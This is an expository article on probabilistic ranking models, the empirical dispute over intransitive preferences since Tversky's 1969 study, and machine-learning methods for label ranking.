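Mallows began with a central ranking and made other rankings less probable the more they differ from it. The usual measure of difference, the Kendall distance, is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. B, A, C differs from A, B, C on one pair, and C, B, A differs on all three. If d is the distance from the central ranking, a ranking has probability

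φ^d / Z

where φ lies between 0 and 1. At φ = 1/2, every additional disagreement halves the probability. Z makes the probabilities sum to 1, and for m options it equals 1 × (1 + φ) × (1 + φ + φ²) and so on, up to a factor with m terms.

Elkind and Shah, in *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational*, describe a process, which they trace to the eighteenth-century French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet, that leads to the same formula. A voter compares every pair separately and gets each one right with probability p. If the answers form a circle, the voter discards them all and starts again. This gives φ = (1 − p)/p, so φ = 1/2 corresponds to p = 2/3. At that value, a voter comparing three options would have to start again 22 percent of the time. This is the account of Mara's choices as independent slips, with the added rule that she repeats any morning on which she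 contradicts herself.

The likelihood of a possible central ranking is the product of the probabilities it gives to the observed rankings. Z is the same for every possible centre, so the likelihood is highest for the ranking with the fewest total disagreements with the data, whatever the value of φ. Social choice theorists call this the Kemeny ranking. It is easy to find when the majority preferences on all pairs are consistent with a single order, because that order is the Kemeny ranking. When the majority preferences form cycles, any ranking must contradict some of them, and it can be very hard to work out which ones to contradict. Ten options have about 3.6 million possible rankings, and twenty have 2.4 × 10¹⁸. The problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a power of the number of options.

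Analysts therefore settle for good approximations. One method starts with any ranking and swaps two neighbours whenever most people prefer the lower one, until no such swap remains. Another ranks the options by Borda count, their average rate of winning against the others. The resulting ranking has at most five times the minimum number of disagreements.

### The two models on three options

The table compares Plackett–Luce with strengths 4, 2 and 1 to Mallows with the central ranking A, B, C and φ = 1/2.

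| Ranking | Disagreements with A, B, C | Plackett–Luce | Mallows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 8/21 (38.1%) | 8/21 (38.1%) |
| A, C, B | 1 | 4/21 (19.0%) | 4/21 (19.0%) |
| B, A, C | 1 | 8/35 (22.9%) | 4/21 (19.0%) |
| B, C, A | 2 | 2/35 (5.7%) | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| C, A, B | 2 | 2/21 (9.5%) | 2/21 (9.5%) |
| C, B, A | 3 | 1/21 (4.8%) | 1/21 (4.8%) |

The two models give the same probability to four of the six rankings, and the same chance of each option coming first. They differ only on the two rankings that put B first. In the Plackett–Luce model, A beats C for second place at odds of 4 to 1, because A is four times as strong as C. In the Mallows model the odds are 2 to 1, because putting C above A adds only one disagreement. An analyst would need roughly 130 rankings for this difference to reach two standard errors.

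The match is this close because strengths of 4, 2 and 1 are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. With strengths of 10, 9 and 1, A and B would be nearly tied and C would be far behind. No Mallows model can reproduce that pattern, because any two neighbours in its central ranking have the same odds, 1 to φ. Plackett–Luce is more flexible in this respect because it has nine free numbers for ten options, while Mallows has a central ranking and one number.

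Neither model reliably gives exact probabilities. Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested versions of both models that predict rankings from a person's features. The predicted probabilities often failed to match how frequently the rankings occurred, especially when there were many options.

### Several types of people

A single Mallows model has one central ranking, so it poorly describes a population with several distinct tastes. A mixture of Mallows models divides people into types, each with its own share of the population, central ranking and φ. Earlier methods for fitting mixtures required fairly complete data, such as full rankings or everyone's top few options. *Learning Mallows Models with Pairwise Preferences* (Lu and Boutilier, 2011) introduced the first method that works with any collection of pairwise answers, as long as no individual's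 answers form a cycle.

Their method starts with a guess at the types. For each person, it draws several complete rankings that agree with the person's answers and assigns each ranking to a type. It then re-estimates each type's share, central ranking and φ from the rankings assigned to it, and repeats these steps until the estimates settle.

The difficult part is drawing the complete rankings, because even counting the rankings that agree with a set of answers can take impossibly long. Lu and Boutilier use an approximation that inserts the options one at a time in the order of the central ranking, allowing only positions that don't contradict the answers. For example, suppose φ = 1/2, the central ranking is ABC, and a person has said only that they prefer A to C. The approximation draws ABC 44 percent of the time, ACB 22 percent and BAC 33 percent, while the correct figures are 50, 25 and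 25. The error can be severe in contrived cases, but in simulations it averaged only 1 to 5 percent on their measure.

They tried the method on 5,000 complete rankings of ten kinds of sushi, fitting the model to 3,500 and checking it on the rest. It worked well when they revealed a random 30 to 50 percent of each person's pairwise preferences, and noticeably worse at 20 percent. With complete rankings, six types of similar size gave a good fit. Fatty tuna came first or second for five of them. Sea urchin came first or second for three types and last for the other three, so a single central ranking would have hidden a roughly even split in the population. Two members of the same type would still often disagree, because φ was between 0.61 and 0.74. At those values, each member ranks two sushi that are adjacent in the type's central ranking in that same order only 57 to 62 percent of the time.

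They also converted about 6,000 people's ratings of 200 films into pairwise preferences. The model fit best with five or ten types, and with five, φ was 0.97 or 0.98. At φ = 0.98, the choice between neighbouring films is close to a coin toss, but small tendencies add up over a long list, so a film ranked 100 places above another wins about 80 percent of the time.

In 2014 they published a longer version, *Effective Sampling and Learning for Mallows Models with Pairwise-Preference Data*, in which they used the six sushi types to predict preferences they had hidden. On average, the model gave the wrong answer a probability of 0.43 when given none of a person's pairwise preferences and 0.35 when given 42 percent of them, compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. When it was given 83 percent, the figure rose to 0.44, because the remaining pairs were mostly items close together in the person's ranking,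 which are the hardest to predict.

### Allowing circular answers

Real answers sometimes form circles. Elkind and Shah handle them by removing the restart from Condorcet's process, so that a voter's answers stand even if they contradict each other. They also allow the truth to be circular, since people may compare options on several qualities at once. The true winner is the option that is better than every other, but there may be no winner if the truth is circular.

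Dropping the requirement of a consistent order makes the pairs independent and the calculation easy. If n(a, b) people chose a over b, the probability that a is the true winner is proportional to the product, over every other option b, of

1 / (1 + φ^(n(a, b) − n(b, a)))

A computer can evaluate this quickly for any number of options, whereas finding the likeliest winner under the standard Mallows model is NP-hard.

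The result can depend heavily on the assumed level of noise. Suppose 15 people compare three options. A beats both B and C by 8 votes to 7, while B beats C by 15 to 0. If people judge each pair correctly more than about 62 percent of the time, A is the most likely winner because it won both contests. If they are less reliable, a one-vote margin is weak evidence, and B is more likely because it beat C unanimously. As people's judgments approach pure guessing, the most likely winner is always an option with the highest Borda count.

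## Are circular choices noise or preference? The dispute since 1969

Elkind and Shah's model allows preferences to be circular, but researchers disagree about whether anyone has such preferences. A single circle is weak evidence, because slips alone would sometimes make Mara's answers circular. In *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), the psychologist Amos Tversky therefore looked for people who kept choosing in circles when he repeated the same questions many times. He reported finding several, and others have disputed his reading of their choices ever since.

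### Tversky's gambles

Tversky used five gambles, labelled a to e. Gamble a paid $5.00 with a chance of 7/24 and nothing otherwise. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but raised the chance of winning by 1/24, so gamble e paid $4.00 with a chance of 11/24. The average payout rose from $1.46 for a to $1.83 for e. Cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in prize were easier to judge than small differences in chance. Tversky expected some people to pick the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the series and the better chance when they were far apart.

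He tested this on 18 Harvard undergraduates and kept the eight who already seemed to choose that way. They came back once a week for five weeks and chose between every pair of gambles four times per session, with other gambles mixed in so they would not remember their earlier answers. At the end of each session they played one of their chosen gambles for money. The table shows how often one participant chose the gamble in each row over the gamble in each column, out of 20 choices per pair.

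| | over b | over c | over d | over e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: $5.00, chance 7/24 | 75% | 70% | 45% | 15% |
| b: $4.75, chance 8/24 | | 85% | 65% | 40% |
| c: $4.50, chance 9/24 | | | 80% | 60% |
| d: $4.25, chance 10/24 | | | | 85% |

This student chose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e at least 75 percent of the time, but chose e over a 85 percent of the time.

Tversky counted an option as preferred if the person chose it more than half the time, so he was testing weak stochastic transitivity. Someone with one fixed ranking who errs less than half the time on every pair will always pass this test, because most of their choices on each pair follow the ranking. Six of the eight students failed it. To allow for chance, Tversky calculated how probable each student's choices were under the best-fitting choice probabilities, and again after setting every probability that violated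 transitivity to one half. The difference was significant at the 5 percent level for five students. All the violations were also in the direction he had predicted, whereas random errors should produce circles in both directions.

Tversky had selected the students who took part, so his experiment could not show how common circular choices are, and he did not claim that it could. The students were almost certain that their preferences were transitive.

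### Ignoring small differences

Tversky thought these students were following a rule called a lexicographic semiorder, in which they took the better chance of winning if the chances differed by enough to matter, and otherwise took the larger prize. If a difference has to be at least 3/24 to matter, this rule gives the majority choice on all ten pairs in the table.

The rule can be sensible when information is unreliable. An employer who cares most about intelligence might treat two applicants as equally bright if their test scores are within 3 points, and then hire the more experienced one. In a second experiment, Tversky asked students to choose between college applicants described by their intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills. He selected 15 of 36 students and created new applicants based on the difference in ability that each student seemed to ignore. Choices were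 circular in 31 percent of the triples of applicants, close to the 30 percent expected under the rule and above the 20 percent expected under the best-fitting transitive probabilities.

People can also choose in circles without ignoring anything. Suppose someone compares the gambles one attribute at a time and adds up the advantages. Every 25 cents of prize counts for 1 point, and an advantage of n steps in the chance of winning counts for 0.4n² points. The larger prize outweighs the better chance by 1 point to 0.4 between neighbours, and by 2 to 1.6 between gambles two steps apart. At three steps, the better chance outweighs the larger prize by 3.6 to 3. This person makes the same ten choices as someone who follows the threshold rule. Tversky proved that when options differ on three or more attributes, adding up advantages guarantees transitive choices only if the points for each attribute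 are proportional to the difference in value. Ranyard, Montgomery, Luckman and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, compared the two kinds of rule and worked out which settings of a simplified additive rule lead to circles.

### Consistent people whose majorities form a circle

Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, object that weak stochastic transitivity is the wrong test if preferences change. They imagine a professor who lets a student propose two meeting places and always picks the one nearer to where she is teaching that day. She teaches equally often in three buildings. Ranked from nearest to farthest, the places are ABC from the first building, BCA from the second and CAB from the third.

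| Her ranking that day | A over B | B over C | C over A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | yes | yes | no |
| B, C, A | no | yes | yes |
| C, A, B | yes | no | yes |

Her ranking of the places is consistent on any given day, but over the term she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, in each case two thirds of the time. The pooled choices of the drinks customers raised the same puzzle, but here all the choices come from one person.

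The table also suggests a better test. Each of these three rankings has two yeses, and the other three possible rankings (ACB, BAC and CBA) have one each. No consistent ranking has three yeses or none, since either would be a circle. However often a person switches between rankings, the average number of yeses must therefore lie between 1 and 2. That average is the sum of the three choice probabilities, so

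1 ≤ P(A over B) + P(B over C) + P(C over A) ≤ 2

This is the triangle inequality. The professor's total is exactly 2, which satisfies it. If she made each of the three choices 75 percent of the time, the total would be 2.25, and no mixture of consistent rankings could explain her choices. With up to five options, some mixture of rankings can explain any choice probabilities that satisfy the inequality for every triple.

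The choices of Tversky's student break the inequality on six of the ten triples. The largest total is 2.15, but with 20 choices per pair, the standard error on such a total is about 0.17. When Regenwetter and colleagues tested all the triples together, the student's choices were well within what chance would produce. Six of Tversky's eight students broke the inequality somewhere, but the violation was statistically significant for only one of them.

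Tversky's original test also had a statistical flaw. Iverson and Falmagne showed in 1985 that the usual chi-square distribution does not apply when the best-fitting probabilities lie on the boundary of what a hypothesis allows, as Tversky's values of one half did. With the correct distribution, only one student significantly violated weak stochastic transitivity. Regenwetter and colleagues counted 110 later studies that nevertheless reported Tversky's violations as fact.

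They then repeated the experiment with 18 students at the University of Illinois, without preselecting them. They adjusted the prizes for inflation, to between $22.40 and $28.00, and added a second set of cash gambles and a set with prizes such as sandwiches and film rentals. Each student again chose 20 times between every pair. In 54 tests, one for each student and set of gambles, they found two significant violations, both by the same student, while chance alone would produce two or three.

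A test that rarely detects violations would give the same result. To check whether theirs was that weak, they simulated 1,000 sets of choice probabilities that break the inequality, and the test detected 77 percent of them. But they spread these sets evenly over everything the inequality rules out, so we can infer little from that figure about how well the test detects people who break it only slightly. Circular preferences can even satisfy the inequality. Someone who always prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but gives the wrong answer a third of the time, has the same choice probabilities as the professor.

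### Telling errors from changes of preference

The psychologist Michael Birnbaum argues in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (2021) that the triangle inequality can mislead in both directions. Suppose someone always ranks the options X, Y, Z but errs 10 percent of the time on X against Y and on Y against Z, and 30 percent of the time on X against Z. The probabilities of choosing X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X then add up to 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.1, which exceeds the inequality's limit of 2 although the preference is transitive. This happens only when the error rate on X against Z exceeds the other two combined, which is unusual because most models predict the fewest errors on the pair that is furthest apart.

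Suppose someone prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X a third of the time, reverses all three preferences another third of the time, and ranks the options X, Y, Z the rest of the time. The choice probabilities are then 2/3 for X over Y, 2/3 for Y over Z and 1/3 for Z over X. They satisfy both the triangle inequality and weak stochastic transitivity, even though the person's preferences are circular two thirds of the time.

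Birnbaum's remedy is to ask each question twice within a short session and to assume that preferences do not change in between. Any change of answer is then an error. If the error rate on a question is e, the person can give a right answer followed by a wrong one or the reverse, so the answers differ with probability

(1 − e)e + e(1 − e) = 2e(1 − e)

*Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007) points out that if people change their answer to a question 32 percent of the time when asked it again, its error rate is 20 percent. The same data also show how common each preference is. If 34 percent choose A both times, half of all respondents must truly prefer A, because 0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.34.

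When there are three questions, asked in two rounds, the researcher looks for people who repeat the same circle. At an error rate of 20 percent, a person with a fixed transitive ranking gives circular answers in 16 percent of rounds but repeats the same circle in both rounds less than 2 percent of the time. A person whose preference really is circular repeats that circle 26 percent of the time. Birnbaum and Gutierrez gave Tversky's gambles to hundreds of people, and very few repeated a circle. Slightly more did so when they saw the chances as pie charts without numbers, as Tversky's students had.

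This method depends on preferences staying fixed during a session. The snack choices that Zylberberg and colleagues analysed suggest that tastes can drift within one, so some of the "errors" may be real changes of mind.

### Lotteries built to produce circles

Tversky's gambles may have been poor at producing circular choices. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, designed new ones based on a paradox that Steinhaus and Trybula described in 1959. Three lotteries, each with three equally likely prizes in pounds, illustrate the paradox. X pays 15, 15 or 3, Y pays 10 every time, and Z pays 27, 5 or 5. If the draws are independent, X pays more than Y two times in three, Y pays more than Z two times in three, and Z pays more than X five times in nine. Anyone who always picks the lottery that is more likely to pay the larger prize will choose in a circle without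 making any mistakes.

One hundred students at the University of Warwick answered every pairwise question twice for ten triples of this kind and for one comparison triple of a more traditional design. For the ten triples, an average of 26.5 percent of the sets of three answers were circular, against 6 percent for the comparison triple. For X, Y and Z, the figure was 59 percent. Most of the circles ran opposite to the paradox, with students choosing Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z.

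Butler and Pogrebna argue that noise could not produce so many circles. They put the maximum at 25 percent for people with fixed rankings and random errors, and at 8/27, or 29.6 percent, for people who draw a new ranking for every question. Both limits are too low. The 25 percent limit holds only if people err no more often on the pair that is furthest apart than on the other two. Without this assumption, the maximum is 50 percent. The 8/27 limit covers circles in only one direction. Someone who switches rankings like the professor will also produce the reverse circle 1/27 of the time, for a total of one third. The 59 percent exceeds all of these limits, but the 26.5 percent average is below both corrected limits.

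The repeated answers are stronger evidence. Excluding the comparison triple, there were 1,000 combinations of a student and a triple. In 366 of them, the student gave the same three answers both times, and 117 of those 366 sets of answers were circular. For the comparison triple, only one of the 52 repeated sets was circular.

When the students chose from all three lotteries at once, they picked Y 48.5 percent of the time, although they had chosen Y over Z only 35.5 percent of the time when offered just those two. Anyone who ranks Y first must rank it above Z, so a stable mixture of consistent rankings could not produce these figures. But adding X to the menu may have changed how students compared Y and Z, so the figures do not prove that the pairwise preferences were circular.

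Birnbaum reanalysed these data in 2020, estimating an error rate for each question. He found significant evidence of circular preferences in four of the 11 triples. He couldn't tell whether many students had such preferences occasionally or a few had them all the time, so he ran a longer experiment. Twenty-two people answered every question twice in each of 30 sessions. Most made choices consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of circular preferences at least part of the time.

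Fourteen of the 22 also changed their preferences during the study. For 21 of the 22, answers differed more between sessions that were further apart. This is a problem for the analysis by Regenwetter and colleagues, which treats repeated choices as independent draws from one unchanging distribution.

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times as well as choice frequencies, on the principle that people decide faster when their preference is stronger. They reanalysed one experiment with 60 people who made 960 choices each, and the smaller lottery experiment by Kalenscher and colleagues, with 30 people. They looked at closed chains of pairs, such as a–b, b–c and c–a, and kept those in which their method could determine the person's preference on every pair. In the larger experiment, they kept 21 percent of the chains, and on average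 19 percent of those were circular. In the smaller one, they kept 54 percent, of which 14 percent were circular on average.

Alós-Ferrer and his co-authors conclude that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain such circles, provided that stronger preferences produce faster choices. Their proof assumes exact choice frequencies, but the data are limited. One of the circles they present as genuine includes a pair in which the person chose one option 12 times out of 20, which is less than one standard error from an even split. On the other hand, they treat their count of circles as a lower bound, because people may also have had circular preferences on the chains that the method could not settle.

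The newest experiments suggest that circular choices depend partly on how the options are displayed. *Within-alternative processing supports transitivity of preferences in multiattribute choice* (2026) reports violations of transitivity in three experiments, using the statistical method that Regenwetter and colleagues recommend. Participants were much more often transitive when the display helped them judge each option as a whole. Tversky had expected this, as he thought that people would tend to give each option an overall value if they saw options one at a time, and to add up differences if they saw them attribute by attribute.

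### Fitting one score per option

The Bradley–Terry and Plackett–Luce models and Thurstone's Case V all score each option separately, so they imply weak stochastic transitivity. An analyst can still fit them to circular choices, but the results can be badly misleading.

Tversky's student faced each gamble in 80 choices, and gambles a to e won 41, 43, 37, 39 and 40 of them. The Bradley–Terry model is fitted to match each gamble's total wins, so it gives all five nearly the same score. It predicts that the student will choose either gamble in a pair 44 to 56 percent of the time, as if they hardly cared which one they got. But the student chose d over e 85 percent of the time, and e over a just as often. More choices of the same kind would make the fitted scores more precise but would not improve these predictions.

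What the analyst should do instead depends on why the circle appeared. If the student switches between consistent rankings, a mixture model can describe the choices with a separate set of scores for each ranking. The analyst could also look for what triggers the switch, as the professor's student could have done by checking her timetable.

If the preference itself is circular, no set of scores can represent it. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues use a function v(x, y) of two options that is positive when the person prefers x to y. Ordinary utility is the special case in which v(x, y) = u(x) − u(y). The general function can represent any pattern of pairwise preferences, but it needs a separate number for every pair of options. It may also fail to identify a best option, as with Tversky's student, who for every gamble chose at least one other over it more than half the time.

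## Predicting a person's ranking of options, or label ranking, from 2003

*Multi-Prototype Label Ranking with Novel Pairwise-to-Total-Rank Aggregation* (Grbovic, Djuric and Vucetic, 2013) motivates label ranking with the example of a news site that wants to show a new reader the right topics. The site has no choices from that reader to analyze, only details entered at sign-up, such as age, gender and location. It has the same details for its existing readers and also knows what they read. Label ranking learns from the existing readers' data to predict how the new reader would rank the topics.

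Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2003), in *Pairwise Preference Learning and Ranking*, define label ranking as learning a function that gives a complete ranking of a fixed list of options, called labels, for anyone whose features we know. The training data consist of people described by features, with some pairwise preferences for each person. A person may have compared only a few pairs, and their preferences may form a cycle. Ordinary classification, which predicts a single label, is a special case. If we know only someone's favourite among ten topics, we know nine preferences, one for the favourite over each of the others.

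### One classifier per pair

Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier train a separate classifier for each pair of options to predict which of the two a person prefers, using only data from people who revealed a preference on that pair. Five options need 10 classifiers and 20 options need 190. To predict a new person's ranking, they run every classifier on that person's features, count each prediction as a vote for the preferred option, and rank the options by their votes.

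Hüllermeier, Fürnkranz and colleagues (2008), in *Label Ranking by Learning Pairwise Preferences*, named this method ranking by pairwise comparison and illustrated it with three options and three yes-or-no features. If the training examples are people, the data look like this:

| Features (1 = yes, 0 = no) | Known preferences |
|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | a over b, b over c |
| 1, 1, 0 | a over b, c over b |
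| 1, 0, 1 | b over a |
| 1, 0, 0 | b over a, a over c |
| 0, 0, 0 | c over a |
| 0, 1, 0 | c over b, c over a |
| 0, 1, 1 | a over c |

Four people compared a with b, three compared b with c, and four compared a with c. The three classifiers might learn these rules:

- a over b if the second feature is 1, otherwise b over a
- b over c if the third feature is 1, otherwise c over b
- a over c if the first or third feature is 1, otherwise c over a

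For a new person with features 0, 0, 1, the rules predict b over a, b over c and a over c. Option b gets two votes, a gets one and c gets none, so the predicted ranking is b, a, c. (The diagram in the 2008 paper shows a, b, c, which does not follow from its rules.)

The rules can also contradict each other. For a person with features 1, 0, 0, they predict b over a, a over c and c over b, so every option gets one vote. This cycle arises because the three rules are learned separately, so it isn't evidence that the person's preferences are circular. In 2003, Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier broke such ties in favour of the option that people most often ranked first, and broke any remaining ties at random.

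The 2008 version makes ties rarer by using classifiers that output probabilities. An option's score is the sum of its predicted probabilities of beating each of the others. Suppose that among people with certain features, 60 percent rank three options A, B, C and 40 percent rank them B, C, A. If the classifiers have learned the pairwise probabilities exactly, they produce this matrix:

| | over A | over B | over C | Score |
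|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.4 | | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | | 0.4 |

The predicted ranking is B, A, C. This may seem strange, because most people in the group prefer A to each of the other options, and nobody has the predicted ranking.

### The best prediction depends on the cost of errors

Hüllermeier and colleagues proved that weighted voting is the best way to combine the probabilities if one judges predictions by Spearman's rank correlation. This measure takes the difference between each option's predicted and true position, squares it and adds up the squares. If the total is D and there are m options, the correlation is

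1 − 6D / (m(m² − 1))

It is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones.

An option's position is 1 plus the number of options ranked above it. Its expected position is therefore 1 plus the sum of the other options' probabilities of beating it, which equals m minus its score. In the example, the expected positions are 1.8 for A, 1.6 for B and 2.6 for C. For each option, the expected squared error is the variance of its true position plus the squared gap between its predicted and expected positions. The prediction affects only the gap, so the best prediction minimizes the sum of these squared gaps. Sorting the options by expected position, which is the same as sorting them by score, does this. The proof assumes that the pairwise probabilities are correct, which Hüllermeier and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption.

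One could instead count the pairs that the prediction puts in the wrong order, as Kendall's tau does. Tau is also 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones, and a tau of 0.8 means that 90 percent of pairs are in the right order. The best prediction is now different:

| Predicted ranking | Expected sum of squared errors | Expected pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 2.4 | 0.8 |
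| B, A, C | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| B, C, A | 3.6 | 1.2 |

The same classifiers can serve both measures, because the expected error under each depends only on the pairwise probabilities. Only the last step changes. The Kemeny ranking minimizes the expected number of wrongly ordered pairs, and a computer can find it by checking every order when there are only a few options.

For longer lists, Grbovic and colleagues propose a faster approximation. It repeatedly takes the strongest remaining preference and inserts the preferred option where it agrees best with the pairwise predictions. They prove that the resulting order achieves at least half the highest possible agreement. This guarantee is weak, because given any order, either that order or its reverse also meets it. In their tests, however, the method outperformed its competitors as the number of options grew.

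Separately trained classifiers can also produce pairwise probabilities that could not come from any population of consistent people. Hüllermeier and colleagues proved that the pairwise probabilities from any mixture of rankings must satisfy the triangle inequality, which psychologists have used to test for circular preferences. Their method does not enforce the inequality, but they report that violations were uncommon.

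### Comparison with utility-based methods

The main alternatives in 2008 gave each option its own utility function. In constraint classification, an option's utility is a weighted sum of the person's features, with different weights for each option. If a traveller prefers the train to the bus, the weights should give the train a higher utility than the bus for someone with that traveller's features. Each known preference adds a constraint of this kind, and the method trains a single large classifier to find weights that satisfy them. The log-linear models in the comparison used the same kind of utilities but fitted them by boosting, which improves the fit in many small steps.

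Training many small classifiers can be much faster than training a large one. Suppose that n people each rank five options, which gives 10 preferences per person, and that doubling the data quadruples the training time. The pairwise method trains 10 classifiers on n examples each, which takes time proportional to 10n². Constraint classification turns each preference into two examples and trains one classifier on all 20n, which takes time proportional to 400n². Its examples also have five times as many features.

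Hüllermeier and colleagues compared the methods on ten data sets. The table shows Kendall's tau and the training time for five of those data sets. For constraint classification, it uses a faster version that processes the examples one at a time.

| Data set | Options | Pairwise comparison | Constraint classification | Log-linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 3 | 0.885 (0.02 s) | 0.836 (0.05 s) | 0.818 (0.8 s) |
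| Wine | 3 | 0.921 (0.06 s) | 0.933 (0.02 s) | 0.942 (0.6 s) |
| Vowel | 11 | 0.647 (0.9 s) | 0.623 (12 s) | 0.601 (36 s) |
| Yeast genes, "diau" | 7 | 0.332 (4 s) | 0.330 (84 s) | 0.321 (27 s) |
| Yeast genes, "spo" | 11 | 0.140 (11 s) | 0.138 (344 s) | 0.132 (62 s) |

The pairwise method was about as accurate as the fast version of constraint classification and usually much quicker to train. With a standard classifier, constraint classification took almost five hours to train on the vowel data and more than seven days on the "spo" data. The pairwise method made predictions more slowly, but still in under a tenth of a second.

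The gene data rank moments in time by how active a gene was. For the other data sets, Hüllermeier and colleagues took ordinary classification data and ranked the labels by the probabilities that a simple classifier gave them. Neither kind of data records what people prefer, so although the results are good evidence about speed, they don't show which method would best predict human preferences.

The pairwise method also needs more data. When Hüllermeier and colleagues deleted labels at random from the training rankings, all three methods still performed well, but the pairwise method was the most sensitive to the missing labels and the log-linear model the least. With 11 options, the pairwise method has to train 55 classifiers, while the others learn only 11 utility functions. A pair also remains in the data only if both of its labels do, so if each label has a 50 percent chance of deletion,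 only a quarter of the pairs remain on average.

Accuracy also depends on which preferences are missing. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier simulated an agent that ranks actions by expected utility, and trained their classifiers on 1,000 of its rankings. With ten actions and complete rankings, the classifiers mispredicted the agent's first choice 15.8 percent of the time. When the training data included only the agent's first choices, the error rate rose only to 16.7 percent, but the average Spearman correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.71. When they instead removed every preference that involved the first choice, the correlation stayed at 0.94 and the error rate rose to 24.3 percent. If a site's readers resemble this agent, it can thus predict a reader's favourite topic nearly as well from other readers' favourites as from their full rankings.

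### Learning from similar people

Zhou and Qiu (2016), in *Random forest for label ranking*, point out that a classifier that minimizes errors on pairs does not necessarily give the best rankings. An alternative is to fit a probability model to whole rankings. Cheng, Dembczyński and Hüllermeier (2010), in *Label Ranking Methods based on the Plackett-Luce Model*, favour this approach because it turns learning into a standard maximum likelihood problem.

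Cheng, Hühn and Hüllermeier (2009), in *Decision Tree and Instance-Based Learning for Label Ranking*, fit such a model locally. To predict someone's ranking, they find the people in the training data with the most similar features, fit a Mallows model to those people's rankings, and predict its central ranking. Suppose three of the five most similar people rank the options A, B, C, one ranks them B, A, C and one A, C, B. The central ranking is A, B, C, and the best-fitting φ is about 0.20. The model then gives A an 83 percent chance of ranking above B, close to the four in five people who prefer A. It gives A a 94 percent chance of ranking above C, although all five prefer A to C. A lower φ means that the similar people agree more, so the fit also indicates how far to trust the prediction.

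Cheng and colleagues also use decision trees, which divide people into groups through a series of tests on their features. They choose the tests so that the rankings within each group agree as closely as possible. The 2010 paper applies the nearest-neighbour idea to the Plackett–Luce model.

Grbovic and colleagues report that the nearest-neighbour methods had outperformed their competitors. However, a site using these methods has to keep all its training data in memory and fit a new model for every prediction, which may be too slow for choosing advertisements while a page loads. Grbovic and colleagues instead summarize the training data with a limited number of prototypes. Each prototype is an imaginary person with features and a matrix of pairwise preferences. The prediction averages these matrices, giving more weight to prototypes that resemble the new reader.

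Zhou and Qiu reduce the computation with a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. They build each tree as if it had to predict only a person's first choice, because even six options have 720 possible rankings, too many to treat each as a separate class. Each tree places a new person in a group, and the method combines the rankings of the people in those groups by Borda count. They report that its advantage over other methods grew as more of the training rankings were incomplete.

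### Leaving doubtful pairs open

A complete ranking doesn't show whether the method was almost guessing about some pairs. In 2010, Cheng and others proposed predicting a preference only when its probability exceeds a threshold, and abstaining otherwise. They trained many label rankers on the same task and estimated the probability that A is preferred to B as the share of rankers that put A above B.

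Predictions made this way can form a circle, like the choices of the professor who taught in three buildings. If the rankers split equally between A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B, a threshold of 60 percent would predict A over B, B over C, and C over A. Even without a circle, the method might predict A over B and B over C but abstain on A and C, although the two predictions imply A over C. The 2010 method therefore searched for the lowest threshold that avoided circles and then filled in the implied preferences.

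Cheng and Hüllermeier (2011), in *Label Ranking with Abstention*, proved that neither problem can arise if the probabilities come from a Plackett–Luce model or, for most of the commonly used distances between rankings, from a Mallows model. In a Plackett–Luce model, the odds of A over C equal the odds of A over B times the odds of B over C. If both of those odds exceed a threshold of at least 1 to 1, their product must exceed it too. With the earlier strengths of 4, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 67 percent for A over B and for B over C, and 80 percent for A over C. At a threshold of 60 percent, the method predicts the full ranking. At 70 percent, it predicts only that A comes before C.

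A higher threshold makes the remaining predictions more reliable but leaves more pairs undecided. In Cheng and Hüllermeier's experiments, their method achieved a better balance between reliability and the number of pairs decided than the 2010 method, and its predictions were often more accurate as well. However, because the consistency comes from the model, the method would predict an order without circles even if a person's preferences were circular.

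### Predicting ties

A method abstains on a pair when it cannot determine which option the person prefers, and predicts a tie when it estimates that the person likes both equally. For example, viewers who rate films with one to five stars give many films the same rating.

Weighted voting almost never predicts a tie, because two scores are rarely identical. Wang, Alfaro and Bengs (2025), in *A comparative analysis of rank aggregation methods*, therefore treated options as tied when their Borda scores differed by less than a set tolerance. They similarly treated nearly even pairs as draws in Copeland's method, which counts how many other options each option beats. They compared these two methods with six others, including bucket pivot, the standard method for approximating the ranking with ties that is closest to the pairwise probabilities. All eight used the same decision trees, so only the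 last step differed.

With complete training data, bucket pivot did best, with an average place of 1.5 among the eight methods, ahead of Borda at 2.0 and Copeland at 2.7. When 60 percent of the labels were missing, Borda came first with an average place of 1.4, and the other two tied at 2.9. Wang and colleagues conclude that the score-based methods handle incomplete data better, but the differences among these three were not statistically significant at any level of missing data. They also chose the tolerances that worked best on the synthetic data sets that make up most of the test. The results show more clearly that the other five methods did much worse, and that Borda and Copeland usually took about half as long to train as bucket pivot.

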